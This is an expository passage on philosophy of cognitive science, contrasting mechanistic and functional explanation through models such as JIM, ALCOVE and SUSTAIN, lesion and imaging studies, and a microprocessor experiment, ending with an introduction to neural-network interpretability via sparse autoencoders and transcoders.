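A component's location is a different kind of detail from what the component does. It can also be wrong, since the plumber might have picked the wrong box. The same distinctions apply to models of the mind. Replacing the infinite speed of JIM's links with a very high one would correct an error without localising anything. Buckner's dilemma calls for two different repairs, correcting a fiction and supplying the location that an abstraction lacks.

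Povich points out that the details missing from a mechanism sketch may be at the same level as the rest of the model or at a lower one. The one-degree margin is at the same level as the controller's other behaviour, whereas the metal strip that bends inside the sensor is at a lower one. A psychologist can therefore agree that a model has gaps without agreeing that anyone needs to look inside its components.

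### Relevant details

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accused Craver and David Kaplan of believing that more detail is always better. According to Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem*, the charge concerns a requirement they proposed in 2011, which links the variables in an explanatory model to parts and causes in the mechanism. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) answer that a model must reveal some details of a mechanism, but not all, to explain how it works, and that revealing more does not by itself make the model more explanatory.

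The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also reports that Craver's reason for leaving details out is that complete explanations are unwieldy. On this view, the complete description is still the ideal, and a functional model is convenient but incomplete, just as a pocket map is easier to carry than a full survey but contains less information.

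Craver and Kaplan gave a better reason in 2020, arguing that irrelevant details don't belong even in a complete explanation. In a passage Kohar quotes in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, they define the complete mechanism for a phenomenon P, as opposed to an alternative P′, as "the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to that contrast. A factor is constitutively relevant if it belongs to the mechanism and contributes to the phenomenon.

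The contrast can change what belongs in the set. To explain why a bicycle stops instead of rolling on when the rider squeezes the lever, one needs the lever, the cable and the pads. To explain why it takes twelve metres to stop in the rain instead of six, one needs the film of water between the pads and the rim. The cable isn't part of the second explanation because it pulls equally well in wet and dry weather.

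Craver and Kaplan's definition answers Chirimuuta's charge, but also makes it harder to show that a functional model is a sketch. A mechanist has to show that the structure the model leaves out is relevant to the contrast the psychologist wants to explain, not just that it is missing. That would be hard to show for Sternberg's equal slopes, because any circuit that kept the search going after a match would produce them.

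Some explanations in neuroscience seem to lose nothing by leaving out the mechanism. Chirimuuta discusses efficient coding, which explains why a particular computation suits a circuit's job. Neighbouring points in an image, for example, usually have similar brightness. If four of them have values of 100, 101, 101 and 103, it takes fewer bits to transmit 100 and then the changes, 1, 0 and 2. This is a reason for a visual system to respond to differences, and describing the cells that compute them would not strengthen it.

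Craver and Kaplan count such cases as abstract mechanistic explanations whose omissions limit their power. Hochstein observes that appealing to relevance leaves a question open, because models that neuroscientists consider explanatory may not represent even the relevant features of a mechanism. The dispute over efficient coding is partly about which question someone is asking. Details of the cells help explain how a circuit computes differences, but are much less relevant to why computing differences is useful.

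### Abstract descriptions of mechanisms

Other mechanists argue that a good mechanistic explanation can leave out structure. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that scientists can explain some behaviour by the pattern of causal connections in a mechanism, whatever the connected parts are made of. They drew their example from research on small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks.

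One such pattern is the feed-forward loop. A signal activates protein A, which causes the cell to make protein B. The cell makes protein C only when active A and enough B are both present. Suppose B takes ten minutes to build up. A signal lasting four minutes then produces no C, because A stops being active before there is enough B. A signal lasting thirty minutes produces C for the last twenty, and production stops as soon as the signal does. The loop therefore responds only to signals that last long enough for B to build up.

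A reader can work this out from three letters, three arrows and a delay, without knowing any chemistry. The reader can also use the diagram to work out what would happen if the mechanism were different. For example, if the cell needed only B to make C, it would keep making C after the signal ended, until too little B was left.

Levy and Bechtel's argument partly supports functionalism because, if it is right, a description with almost no structural detail can be an explanation. But A, B and C are still identifiable molecules in any particular cell, so a mechanist can accept the argument and still insist that components correspond to parts. The argument would not cover an attention gate that corresponded to no part of the brain.

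Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, go further and hold that even ideally complete mechanistic explanations involve abstraction. Some kinds of abstraction pick out what produces a suitably general phenomenon, and they identify three things that an explanation can select in this way:

- **Complex components.** An account of the circulation can treat a chamber of the heart as one component instead of listing its cells.
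- **Subsets of causal powers.** The account can include the heart's power to contract and omit its power to make a noise.
- **Organisational relations.** The order in which the chambers contract matters, while their exact distance from the liver does not.

This makes it easier to call functional analyses mechanistic, as Piccinini and Craver did in 2011, but harder to call them incomplete. If a complete explanation can leave out whatever is irrelevant to a general phenomenon, a functional analysis of how people in general search their memories might already be complete. In Barberis's terms, Boone and Piccinini strengthen the case for No Distinctness and weaken the case for Subordination.

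Levy makes a related complaint about Craver's treatment of the Hodgkin–Huxley equation. In a passage that Kohar quotes, Levy argues that mechanists have no category for a model that is "deliberately 'sketchy'". He thinks the equation explains a whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events in its membrane, and leaves out the molecular details by design. However, a modeller's intention doesn't settle whether those details are relevant. They are irrelevant to how the combined currents produce the shape of the signal, but relevant to how a toxin that blocks sodium channels will affect the cell.

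### Coarse and fine variables

Michael Rescorla applies Woodward's what-if questions to psychology. In his view, psychologists explain what someone perceives or does by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered certain factors, including the person's mental states. Such an explanation need not describe a mechanism.

Rescorla uses a bridge to show why a finer description may be no better than a coarse one. The bridge collapses if the weight on it exceeds 5,000 kg, and it has just collapsed under 8,356 kg. He considers four variables that could describe the weight:

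| Variable | Possible values | What follows about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| T | More than 5,000 kg, or not | It collapses if more, and stands if not |
| U | 8,356 kg, or any other weight | It collapses at 8,356 kg, but other weights give no definite answer |
| V | Less than 8,356 kg, or not | It collapses if not less, but lower weights give no definite answer |
| W | The exact weight | Every weight gives a definite answer |

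U and V make poor explanations because they group weights that have different effects. A weight other than 8,356 kg might be 4,000 kg, which the bridge would hold, or 6,000 kg, which it would not. T also has only two values, but it separates the weights the bridge would hold from those it would not. Rescorla concludes that W explains the collapse no better than T, although W contains far more information. He takes no position on whether T is better than W. Woodward has suggested that explanations are better when they contain just enough detail for the outcome in question, which would favour T.

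Woodward also calls the relation between the exact weight and the collapse "conditional irrelevance". Given whether the weight exceeds 5,000 kg, its exact value makes no further difference to whether the bridge falls. The exact weight would still affect other outcomes, such as how far the bridge sags before it breaks, so the more detailed variable is useful for explaining more detailed outcomes.

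Rescorla's main examples come from theories in which the visual system combines an image with prior assumptions. People tend to assume, for instance, that light comes from above, and this affects whether they see a shaded patch as a bump or a dent. Suppose that a patch is brighter at the top, so that it must be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light from above has a probability of 0.8, the probability of a bump is

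(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If experience reduced the probability of light from above to 0.4, the probability of a bump would also fall to 0.4, and the person would probably see a dent. Adams, Graf and Ernst ran roughly this experiment in 2004. They let participants touch objects as well as look at them, which shifted the participants' assumption about the light's direction and changed how they saw shaded shapes. The assumption is a coarse variable, because many different brain states might embody it, but changing it has a predictable effect.

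Rescorla accepts some neural details as explanatory. For example, stimulating certain cells in V5, a brain area that responds to movement, changes how fast something appears to move. He counts facts about those cells as explanatory because they answer what-if questions about what people see, but he denies that every other fact about V5 answers such questions.

Siegel and Craver accept that coarse causes can explain events. In their example, Anna's balloon pops while she heats it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law and the hair dryer together explain why the balloon popped, without mentioning molecules. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates in symbols what they want explained. Siegel and Craver call an explanation of the popping etiological,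 because it gives earlier causes, and an explanation of the law constitutive, because it describes the underlying mechanism. They think Rescorla has mistaken a claim about constitutive explanations for a claim about all explanations.

The distinction works well for Rescorla's example of light from above. A change in someone's assumption can explain why they now see a dent, but it does not explain how the visual system combines the assumption with the image. Functional models with several stages are harder to classify. Kaplan and Craver object to models that describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs without its "relevant internal causal structure". Unlike the gas law, JIM and ALCOVE describe a series of internal steps. They fail Kaplan and Craver's test only if internal causal structure has to consist of parts with locations, which functionalists deny.

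### Choosing parts and levels

Requiring an explanation to include only relevant parts helps little unless mechanists can say what a proper part is. Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that they have not. Her example is a nerve cell that releases chemical messengers at one end after receiving them at the other. In the textbook explanation, messengers open channels in the cell's membrane, and sodium flows in. A wave of further channel openings then travels along the cell to the far end, where calcium enters and causes the release.

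Franklin-Hall constructs a rival explanation that divides the cell into four quarters. The messengers change the state of the first quarter, each quarter changes the next, and the last releases messengers. This explanation is true, it describes organised parts, and each step causes the next. But it is obviously a bad explanation, so mechanists need a principle that excludes it.

Craver's tests for real parts don't exclude a quarter of a neuron. Scientists can detect its properties with several kinds of instrument, and they can change one quarter in order to change the next. Quarters are present in healthy cells, and their tendency to pass on a signal is about as stable as the behaviour of the whole cell. They also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, under which a part is a component if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can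 change the part. Damaging a quarter can stop the cell from releasing messengers, and stimulating the cell changes every quarter.

The result affects both sides. Weiskopf argued that the components of functional models can pass Craver's tests, but passing supports them less if quarters of a neuron pass too. A mechanist who rejects a functional component because it doesn't match a real part has to explain what makes a part real.

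What-if questions help to show which explanation is better. The textbook explanation can be used to predict what a drug that blocks calcium channels will do, and the division into four quarters cannot. But by that measure a description of every atom would be better still. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. Mechanists reject explanations that treat a system as a black box, and they think that taking it apart adds explanatory power. Yet they usually recommend stopping at the system's immediate components, one level down, so they have to explain why going further would not add more.

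A mechanist could try to answer with Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance. Given which channels opened and when, the movements of the individual atoms in them make little further difference to whether the cell releases messengers. Franklin-Hall considers this kind of appeal to what makes a difference to an outcome the mechanists' most promising response, though she criticises it elsewhere.

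Even if the answer succeeds, functionalists can use it too. Given that a person compares a test digit with every digit on a list, and given how long each comparison takes, the cells that make the comparisons may make no further difference to the response time. A rule that allows a neuroscientist to leave atoms out of an explanation can therefore allow a psychologist to leave out neurons. To resist this, the mechanist would have to show that the neurons still make a difference when the functional facts stay the same.

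### Structural detail in engineering

Engineers face these choices about devices whose parts they can inspect. Van Eck (2011), in *Functional Decomposition*, describes how they divide devices into functions to specify new designs, reverse engineer existing products and find faults. They disagree about what a function is. Some describe the function of an electric screwdriver as converting screws and electricity into screws, torque, heat and noise, others as loosening and tightening screws, and others as connecting materials.

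Reverse engineering a screwdriver and finding a fault in it require different amounts of structural detail. A competitor who wants to know how a small motor can drive large screws needs details of the whole chain from the battery to the bit. If the motor produces 0.05 newton metres of torque at 6,000 turns a minute, gears with a ratio of 100 to 1 would, ignoring friction, raise the torque to 5 newton metres and reduce the speed to 60 turns a minute. The competitor would want to know the gears' size, material and arrangement, because these affect whether the gears can withstand that torque.

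A repairer whose electric screwdriver hums without turning can begin with a simple description, in which the battery powers the motor, the motor drives the gears and the gears turn the bit. The hum shows that the battery and motor are working, so the fault probably lies further along. The repairer then needs detail about the gears, and perhaps about a single broken tooth, but not about the chemistry of the battery. In a 2015 paper, van Eck argued that explanations of malfunctions, including those in living things, should combine "local specificity and global abstraction".

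These cases count against both "more detail is better" and "less detail is better". They also show why location matters so much in a repair. Someone who knows that a screwdriver has stopped transmitting torque, but not which part transmits it, cannot mend the screwdriver. However, purpose does not fully determine the choice of model. Van Eck found that engineers differ in the functional decompositions they use for the same objective, and argues that this can be rational because they value different things in a model.

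### When location is relevant

Conditional irrelevance suggests that localised explanations are better only in some cases. Adding facts about where a functional model's components are and what they are made of improves the explanation of an outcome if changing those facts, while keeping the model's settings the same, could change the outcome. Otherwise, the added facts make the model more detailed without explaining the outcome any better.

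By this standard, whether the brain rescales items in advance or weights the differences between them is relevant to the effects of an injury but not to the choices that ALCOVE explains in healthy people. Mechanists can make a strong case for localisation when the outcome involves damage, drugs or electrical stimulation, all of which act on physical parts. They need a separate argument when psychologists want to explain why one list takes longer to search than another, or why one category is harder to learn. Multiple realisation makes that argument harder, since a location that helps to explain one system's behaviour may be absent from another system that behaves the same way.

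Looking for a location can also be worthwhile when the location would not improve the explanation. If researchers search the brain for something like JIM's fast enabling links and find that cells synchronise by a different means, they can correct the error in the model. The corrected model may still not need to specify any locations.

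## What counts as a part when a function is spread out

Predicting how an injury or a drug will affect a function requires knowing which parts carry it out. That is simple for the lobster's digestive rhythm, which comes from a small cluster of nerve cells. It is harder when the cells responsible for a function lie in many regions and also have other functions. Mechanists then have to say whether those cells together count as a part of the mechanism.

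### Craver's criteria for real parts

Craver gives four criteria for a real part of a mechanism:

1. It has a stable cluster of properties.
2. It is robust, meaning that researchers can detect it with several devices that work in different ways and rely on different theories.
3. Researchers can intervene on it and manipulate it.
4. It is physiologically plausible, which rules out things that exist only in abnormal conditions.

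Weiskopf argues that an attention gate meets all four criteria. It has a stable effect, stretching or compressing a dimension along which people compare things. Psychologists can detect this effect when people sort items, judge how similar they are, or miss features they are not attending to. Psychologists can also shift attention by rewarding correct answers or disrupt it with distractions. Finally, attention plays a normal role in healthy thought.

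Weiskopf concludes that the criteria, none of which refers to location, apply to good explanations in general, and that Cummins could accept them for the capacities of a whole person. He does not conclude that the gate is part of a mechanism.

The case for the gate's robustness is the weakest of the four. All three ways of detecting it rely on behaviour, whereas researchers can detect an ion channel both by recording currents and by analysing proteins. Behavioural evidence also cannot distinguish one gate for each dimension from many separate adjustments. These tests are therefore better evidence that attention is real than that an attention gate is a single thing.

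### Regions with several functions

Many mechanists also expect a real component to have a location. In *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, Weiskopf cites Bechtel and Hamilton's view that researchers who cannot link an operation to a part should question whether the system performs it.

He replies with a case from research on memory. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for events and for one's own life, and first expected each to be in a different brain region. Burianova and colleagues found that retrieving any of the three involves a common network, which includes the left hippocampus and two other widely separated areas. If different functions need different parts, the shared network is a reason to think psychologists have divided one kind of memory into three.

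Some neuroscientists think that each unit of the brain normally contributes to many tasks, and that each task uses a different combination of units. This is called the hypothesis of neural reuse. A unit's contribution may also depend on what the other units are doing. Weiskopf calls two functions entangled when the places where the brain carries them out are difficult or impossible to separate.

Two functions that use the same brain region do not necessarily share parts. A brain scan averages over many cells, so the functions might use different cells within the region. Weiskopf accepts this possibility, but also that a single structure might perform both functions. He objects to counting such a structure as two parts just because it has two functions, since every function would then have its own part by definition.

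### Networks without a part for each function

Artificial networks provide clear cases of shared structure. Bechtel and Richardson discussed networks that perform a complex function although its subfunctions match no separate parts. Suppose a small network has to pass on two numbers, a and b. One of its middle units computes u = a + b, and the other computes v = a − b. The outputs recover the original numbers as (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. If a is 3 and b is 1, the results are:

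| Change to the network | u | v | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence the second unit | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Silence the first unit | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Raise both units by 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Silencing either unit disrupts both outputs, so neither unit is the part that passes on *a*. But raising both units by the same amount changes the output for *a* and leaves the output for *b* unchanged. An experimenter could therefore control one function without affecting the other, even though both use the same units.

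Bechtel and Richardson still call such networks mechanistic, because the interactions of the simple units explain what the whole does. Weiskopf prefers a different test for the components of a functional model. A component is real if it corresponds to a state of the system that one could change to alter outcomes in a specific way, whether or not that state belongs to a separate part. In the small network, the joint level of the two units passes this test.

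The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that functional components must in the end be "bona fide parts, or states of bona fide parts". The network meets that condition, since the joint level is a state of two real units, but it fails his stricter requirement that each state in a model should correspond to a distinct region of the system. This requirement seems too strong, because it would exclude a function that an experimenter can control precisely.

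Weiskopf's test excludes some successful models. Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that extracts associations between words from a large body of text, can match people's performance on vocabulary tests. But few studies show that intervening on those associations systematically affects how people process words, so he does not count the program as an explanation.

His test is less helpful with brain injuries. When damage to a shared region impairs two functions that a model treats as separate, Weiskopf answers that the model has implications only for how its components behave when the brain is intact, not for interventions on the brain. This protects the model from refutation, but it also means that we cannot use the model to answer questions about injury, as Buckner wanted.

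### Strict and liberal views of parts

Stuart Glennan argued in 2005 that cognitive models are mechanistic even when their parts are highly distributed and "may defy our strategies for localization". His examples were models of how listeners recognise the same vowel in different voices. He thought such a model was mechanistic if it listed components whose activities and interactions produce the phenomenon. Piccinini and Craver also allow components that cannot be neatly localised.

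On this liberal view, nearly every true functional model with causally connected components describes a mechanism. Weiskopf objects that it is then "far from clear what content the notion of a mechanism has anymore". The mechanism ALCOVE describes might include much of the cortex, since people may store examples all over it. If brain regions have several functions, the same cells would also belong to many mechanisms, and it would be hard to say where one mechanism ended and another began.

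A stricter view still requires a mechanism's parts to be spatially organised. A heart, for example, beats only if its chambers and valves are in the right places. This requirement gives "mechanism" a definite meaning, but some good functional models may then not describe mechanisms. If so, Piccinini and Craver's claim that all functional analyses are mechanism sketches would be false.

Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, defends the liberal view. He regards the difficulty of finding scattered parts as a practical problem that brain imaging can reduce. He also argues that the view does not make everything a mechanism, since a mere aggregate, such as a heap of sand, lacks the necessary organisation. This answers only part of the objection, because any system that really had the causal organisation in a functional model would still count as a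 mechanism. The claim that true functional models describe mechanisms would then be close to true by definition.

Some of this disagreement is about words. In the comments on Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, one reader asked what it would take for the phonological loop not to correspond to a mechanistic component. He suggested that if any robust pattern of causes counts as one, the two sides may be describing the same thing under different names. Piccinini replied to the post that a mechanistic model can leave out spatial relations, though it is then more of a sketch. So even on the liberal view, Piccinini and Weiskopf disagree about whether leaving them out makes a model incomplete.

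### Boundaries set by interaction

To tell where a functional component begins and ends, Weiskopf uses Simon's idea that elements form a subsystem by interacting strongly, not by being close together. A functional component can therefore be scattered across the brain.

Suppose Ann and Bob work in London, and Cal and Dee work in Leeds. Ann and Cal exchange 50 messages a day, as do Bob and Dee, while every other pair exchanges two. If we group people by how much they interact, the teams are Ann with Cal and Bob with Dee, although each team is split between two cities.

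This method handles scattered functions well but shared ones less well. If Eve works with Ann and Cal every morning and with Bob and Dee every afternoon, the day's messages connect all five people, and we can distinguish the two teams only by looking at the morning and afternoon separately. Reused brain regions pose the same problem, because a region may interact strongly with different partners during different tasks. Researchers might have to define a subsystem for each task instead of using one map of the brain's subsystems.

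### Mapping SUSTAIN onto the brain

Bradley Love and Todd Gureckis tried to locate the components of a particular model. Love and Gureckis (2007), in *Models in search of a brain*, argue that researchers who localise mental functions have paid too little attention to what they are localising, and that well-specified cognitive models are the proper targets. Their model was SUSTAIN, which adds a cluster when an item is surprising. An earlier conference paper, Gureckis and Love's *Bridging Levels* (2006), proposes this mapping:

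| Function in SUSTAIN | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Creating a new cluster | Hippocampus |
| Signalling how well an item matches existing clusters | Perirhinal cortex, near the hippocampus |
| Monitoring surprise and directing storage and retrieval | Prefrontal cortex |

They tested the mapping on groups in whom this circuit is damaged or immature. To simulate each group, they changed only the setting that controls how readily SUSTAIN forms a new cluster close to an existing one.

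One test used an experiment by Younger and Cohen, who showed infants pictures of imaginary animals. Each animal had three features, and the first two were paired, so a certain head always came with a certain tail. If 1 and 2 stand for the two forms of each feature, the animals were (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (2,2,1) and (2,2,2). The infants then saw (2,2,2), which kept the pairing, and (2,1,1), which broke it. Ten-month-olds looked longer at the one that broke the pairing, and four-month-olds looked at both for about the same time.

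When the setting is low, SUSTAIN puts all the animals in one cluster at their average, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Both test animals differ from this average by 0.5 on every feature, so they are equally familiar. When the setting is higher, SUSTAIN forms clusters at (1, 1, 1.5) and (2, 2, 1.5). The animal that keeps the pairing differs from its nearest cluster by 0.5 on one feature. The animal that breaks it differs from either cluster by 1 on one feature and 0.5 on another, so it is more novel.

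The same setting reproduces a result from people with amnesia, who sorted dot patterns about as well as other people but were worse at recognising ones they had seen. In the simulated sorting task, one cluster was enough for both groups. In the recognition task, the simulated healthy group formed a separate cluster for each of five patterns, while the simulated amnesic group formed only two to four.

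These simulations support the idea that the groups differ in how readily they form clusters, but they are weaker evidence about where clusters form. Gureckis and Love point out that damage anywhere in the circuit could prevent someone from storing a surprising event. They also report that Nosofsky and Zaki simulated the amnesia results with a model that stores individual examples and lets them blur together.

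Weiskopf objects to the mapping because each of these regions also has other functions. *Prelimbic cortex maintains attention to category-relevant information and flexibly updates category representations* supports this with an experiment on rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain. SUSTAIN fitted the damaged rats' learning best with a higher threshold for adding clusters, but the area also seemed to be important for selective attention. This region may therefore serve two of SUSTAIN's components, and forming clusters may depend on more than one region.

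### Brain imaging and the three models

Povich argues from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) evidence that JIM, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are all mechanism sketches. This type of brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity.

For JIM, he describes a 2006 experiment by Hayworth and Biederman that relied on adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it processes the same thing twice in a row. Participants judged whether two line drawings showed the same object. In some drawings, the researchers had deleted every other line and corner from each part of the object. In others, they had deleted half of the parts. The crucial pairs were complements, in which the second drawing contained what was missing from the first, mirror-reversed.

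The first kind of complement shows the same parts with different lines, while the second shows different parts of the same object. The lateral occipital complex, an area known to be involved in object recognition, adapted to the first kind but not the second. Hayworth and Biederman concluded that the area represents an object's parts, not its individual lines or the concept of the whole object. This fits JIM, but it would fit any model that recognises objects by their parts, so it does little to support JIM's particular layers.

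The experiment provides no evidence for the fast enabling links either, and Povich does not expect any. He agrees with Weiskopf that the links are an essential fiction, but says they help the model run without themselves explaining anything. They stand in for whatever really binds an object's features together, and they raise questions, such as whether nerve cells can synchronise without changing one another's activity.

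The evidence on the other two models comes from *Learning the Exception to the Rule* (Davis, Love and Preston, 2012). The researchers scanned 22 people who were learning by trial and error to sort eight cartoon beetles into two groups. Six beetles followed a rule, such as "thick legs belong in hole A", and two were exceptions. The participants knew which feature mattered. Each beetle appeared 30 times over six scanning runs. Participants sorted 87% of the rule-following beetles correctly but only 66% of the exceptions. In a surprise memory test, where guessing would give 50%, they recognised 75% of the exceptions and 45% of the rule-following beetles.

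SUSTAIN can account for this difference in memory because it gives each exception its own cluster and combines the other beetles into shared ones. ALCOVE stores every beetle separately, so it gives no reason to expect better memory for exceptions. Davis and colleagues fitted both models to the participants' behaviour and calculated two quantities for each trial. Recognition strength measured how well the beetle matched what the model had stored, and error measured the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. They then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with each quantity:

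| Quantity | SUSTAIN | ALCOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition strength, while the beetle was on screen | Correlated with activity in the hippocampus and nearby areas | No significant correlation in these areas |
| Error, during feedback | Correlated with activity in the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex | Correlated with activity in similar areas |

When the researchers swapped the two quantities and looked for error while the beetle was on screen and recognition strength during feedback, they found almost nothing in these areas. The match therefore depended on timing as well as place. It was a genuine test of the models because the researchers had not adjusted them to the scans.

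The result favours SUSTAIN over the standard version of ALCOVE, but Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some modified models that store examples make almost the same predictions as SUSTAIN. In a 2013 study that Weiskopf describes, Mack, Preston and Love found that many participants' brain activity fitted a strategy of storing individual examples, while a substantial minority used prototypes or a mixture. People may use different methods for different tasks.

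The scans also give too little information about location to support the mapping. In SUSTAIN, recognition strength is the total activation of all the clusters, so a region whose activity follows that total need not contain any particular cluster. The two quantities also correlated with activity in many other areas, including prefrontal and parietal cortex.

Povich argues that researchers who map models onto the brain in this way rightly treat them as mechanism sketches. Locating a model's components lets researchers answer new questions, such as how damage to the hippocampus would affect sorting. But SUSTAIN's separate clusters would explain why healthy people remember exceptions better even if nobody knew where the clusters were.

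Love has since agreed that this kind of mapping is incomplete. In *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning*, Mok and Love (2023) say that it only shows correlations between a model and the brain, without explaining how nerve cells produce a cluster. They built a version of SUSTAIN from many simple units. When an item appears, the units that respond to it most strongly adjust to respond even more strongly and become more like one another. Over time, they form what Mok and Love call a flock, by analogy with birds.

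In the new model, a flock of units does the job of a cluster. The model reproduced the order of difficulty in the classic category-learning experiment that Kruschke had used to test ALCOVE, with anything from about 50 units to more than three million, and removing some of the units made little difference. If the hippocampus works this way, a cluster corresponds to a definite group of cells that belong together because they respond alike, not because they are next to each other. That would vindicate mechanists who accept scattered parts, but so far the flocks exist only in a simulation.

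### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Researchers can test methods of localisation on a machine whose parts they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which work as switches. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

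| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to one more than the chip's total.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors", as a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by doing arithmetic on numbers held in temporary stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of simpler logic circuits, which are made of transistors, and none of these parts is specific to a game.

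If only Donkey Kong had to subtract before drawing its first picture, disabling a transistor needed for subtraction would stop only that game, but it would stop any other game that was changed to subtract at the start. Researchers who concluded that the transistor was specific to Donkey Kong would have found a real part but given it the wrong function. Craver's criteria would not reveal the mistake, because the transistor has stable properties, researchers can detect and manipulate it, and it is present in every normal chip.

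Correlations were misleading in the same way. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. This is a reason to be cautious about brain scans that correlate with a quantity in a model. But Davis and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the process they were looking for, and Jonas and Kording say that such hypotheses would have helped them too, because they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

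Brains differ from this chip in many ways, and other brain regions can sometimes take over from a damaged one. The experiment also does not support the idea that functions lack locations, since engineers know which area of the chip each module occupies. It failed to reveal those modules because starting a game uses many of them at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. If it had only been adding, for example, damage to an adder would have produced wrong sums.

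## Explaining a neural network through features learned by a second model

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the chip's design, but a trained neural network has no such design. Researchers can read all its weights and activations, and this low-level description determines the output for every input, but it doesn't explain what the network is doing. For example, it doesn't show which of a billion multiplications help to recognise a name and which help to add two numbers.

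### Neurons, attention heads and layers

Much of this research is on language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Most are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, using several "heads" in parallel. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each position using many units called neurons. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read.

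*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence against treating neurons, attention heads or layers, the obvious candidates, as a neural network's functional units. Single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Some representations seem to extend over several layers, while experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit.

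Superposition is one proposed reason why a single neuron can respond to unrelated properties. A network may have to represent more properties than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property its own pattern of activity across many neurons, provided that few properties are present at once. Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties of a text. French text produces activations in the direction (1, 0), legal text in the direction (0, 1), and text about sport in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron responds to both law and sport, so neither label alone describes it. Activations of (3, 4) are ambiguous, because they could come from a text about sport or from a legal text in French. If each property is rare, sport is the better guess, since it requires only one rare property instead of two.

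Older statistical methods for finding the main directions in a set of activations cannot find more directions than there are neurons. Researchers therefore looked for a method that could find more and would use the rarity of each property to choose between explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few directions at a time. Its encoder decides how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions together. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to compare language models, gives the two steps as

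f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of original activations and x̂ is the rebuilt list. ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_dec is a learned direction, and the matching number in f is its strength, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to reduce a loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a common form of it:

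loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many directions or using them strongly, and λ sets its importance. With λ = 1 and the three directions from the example, the activations (3, 4) give:

| Directions used | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at 3, legal at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
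| Sport at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sport at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours sport over French and legal combined, although both rebuild the activations exactly. It also favours a slightly wrong answer over the exact one, so some error would remain however long training lasted.

Researchers usually label a direction by reading the texts that activate it most. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that people use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for the property it represents. The component can be real even if its label names the wrong property.

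Reconstruction error can make a model's predictions worse. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A sparse autoencoder also describes only the activations at one point in a network, not how the network computes the next set from them.

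### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a second network that models the computation of an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few features at a time. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how one feature affects another.

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method based on a variant of this idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a "cross-layer" transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example, the prediction is

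ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

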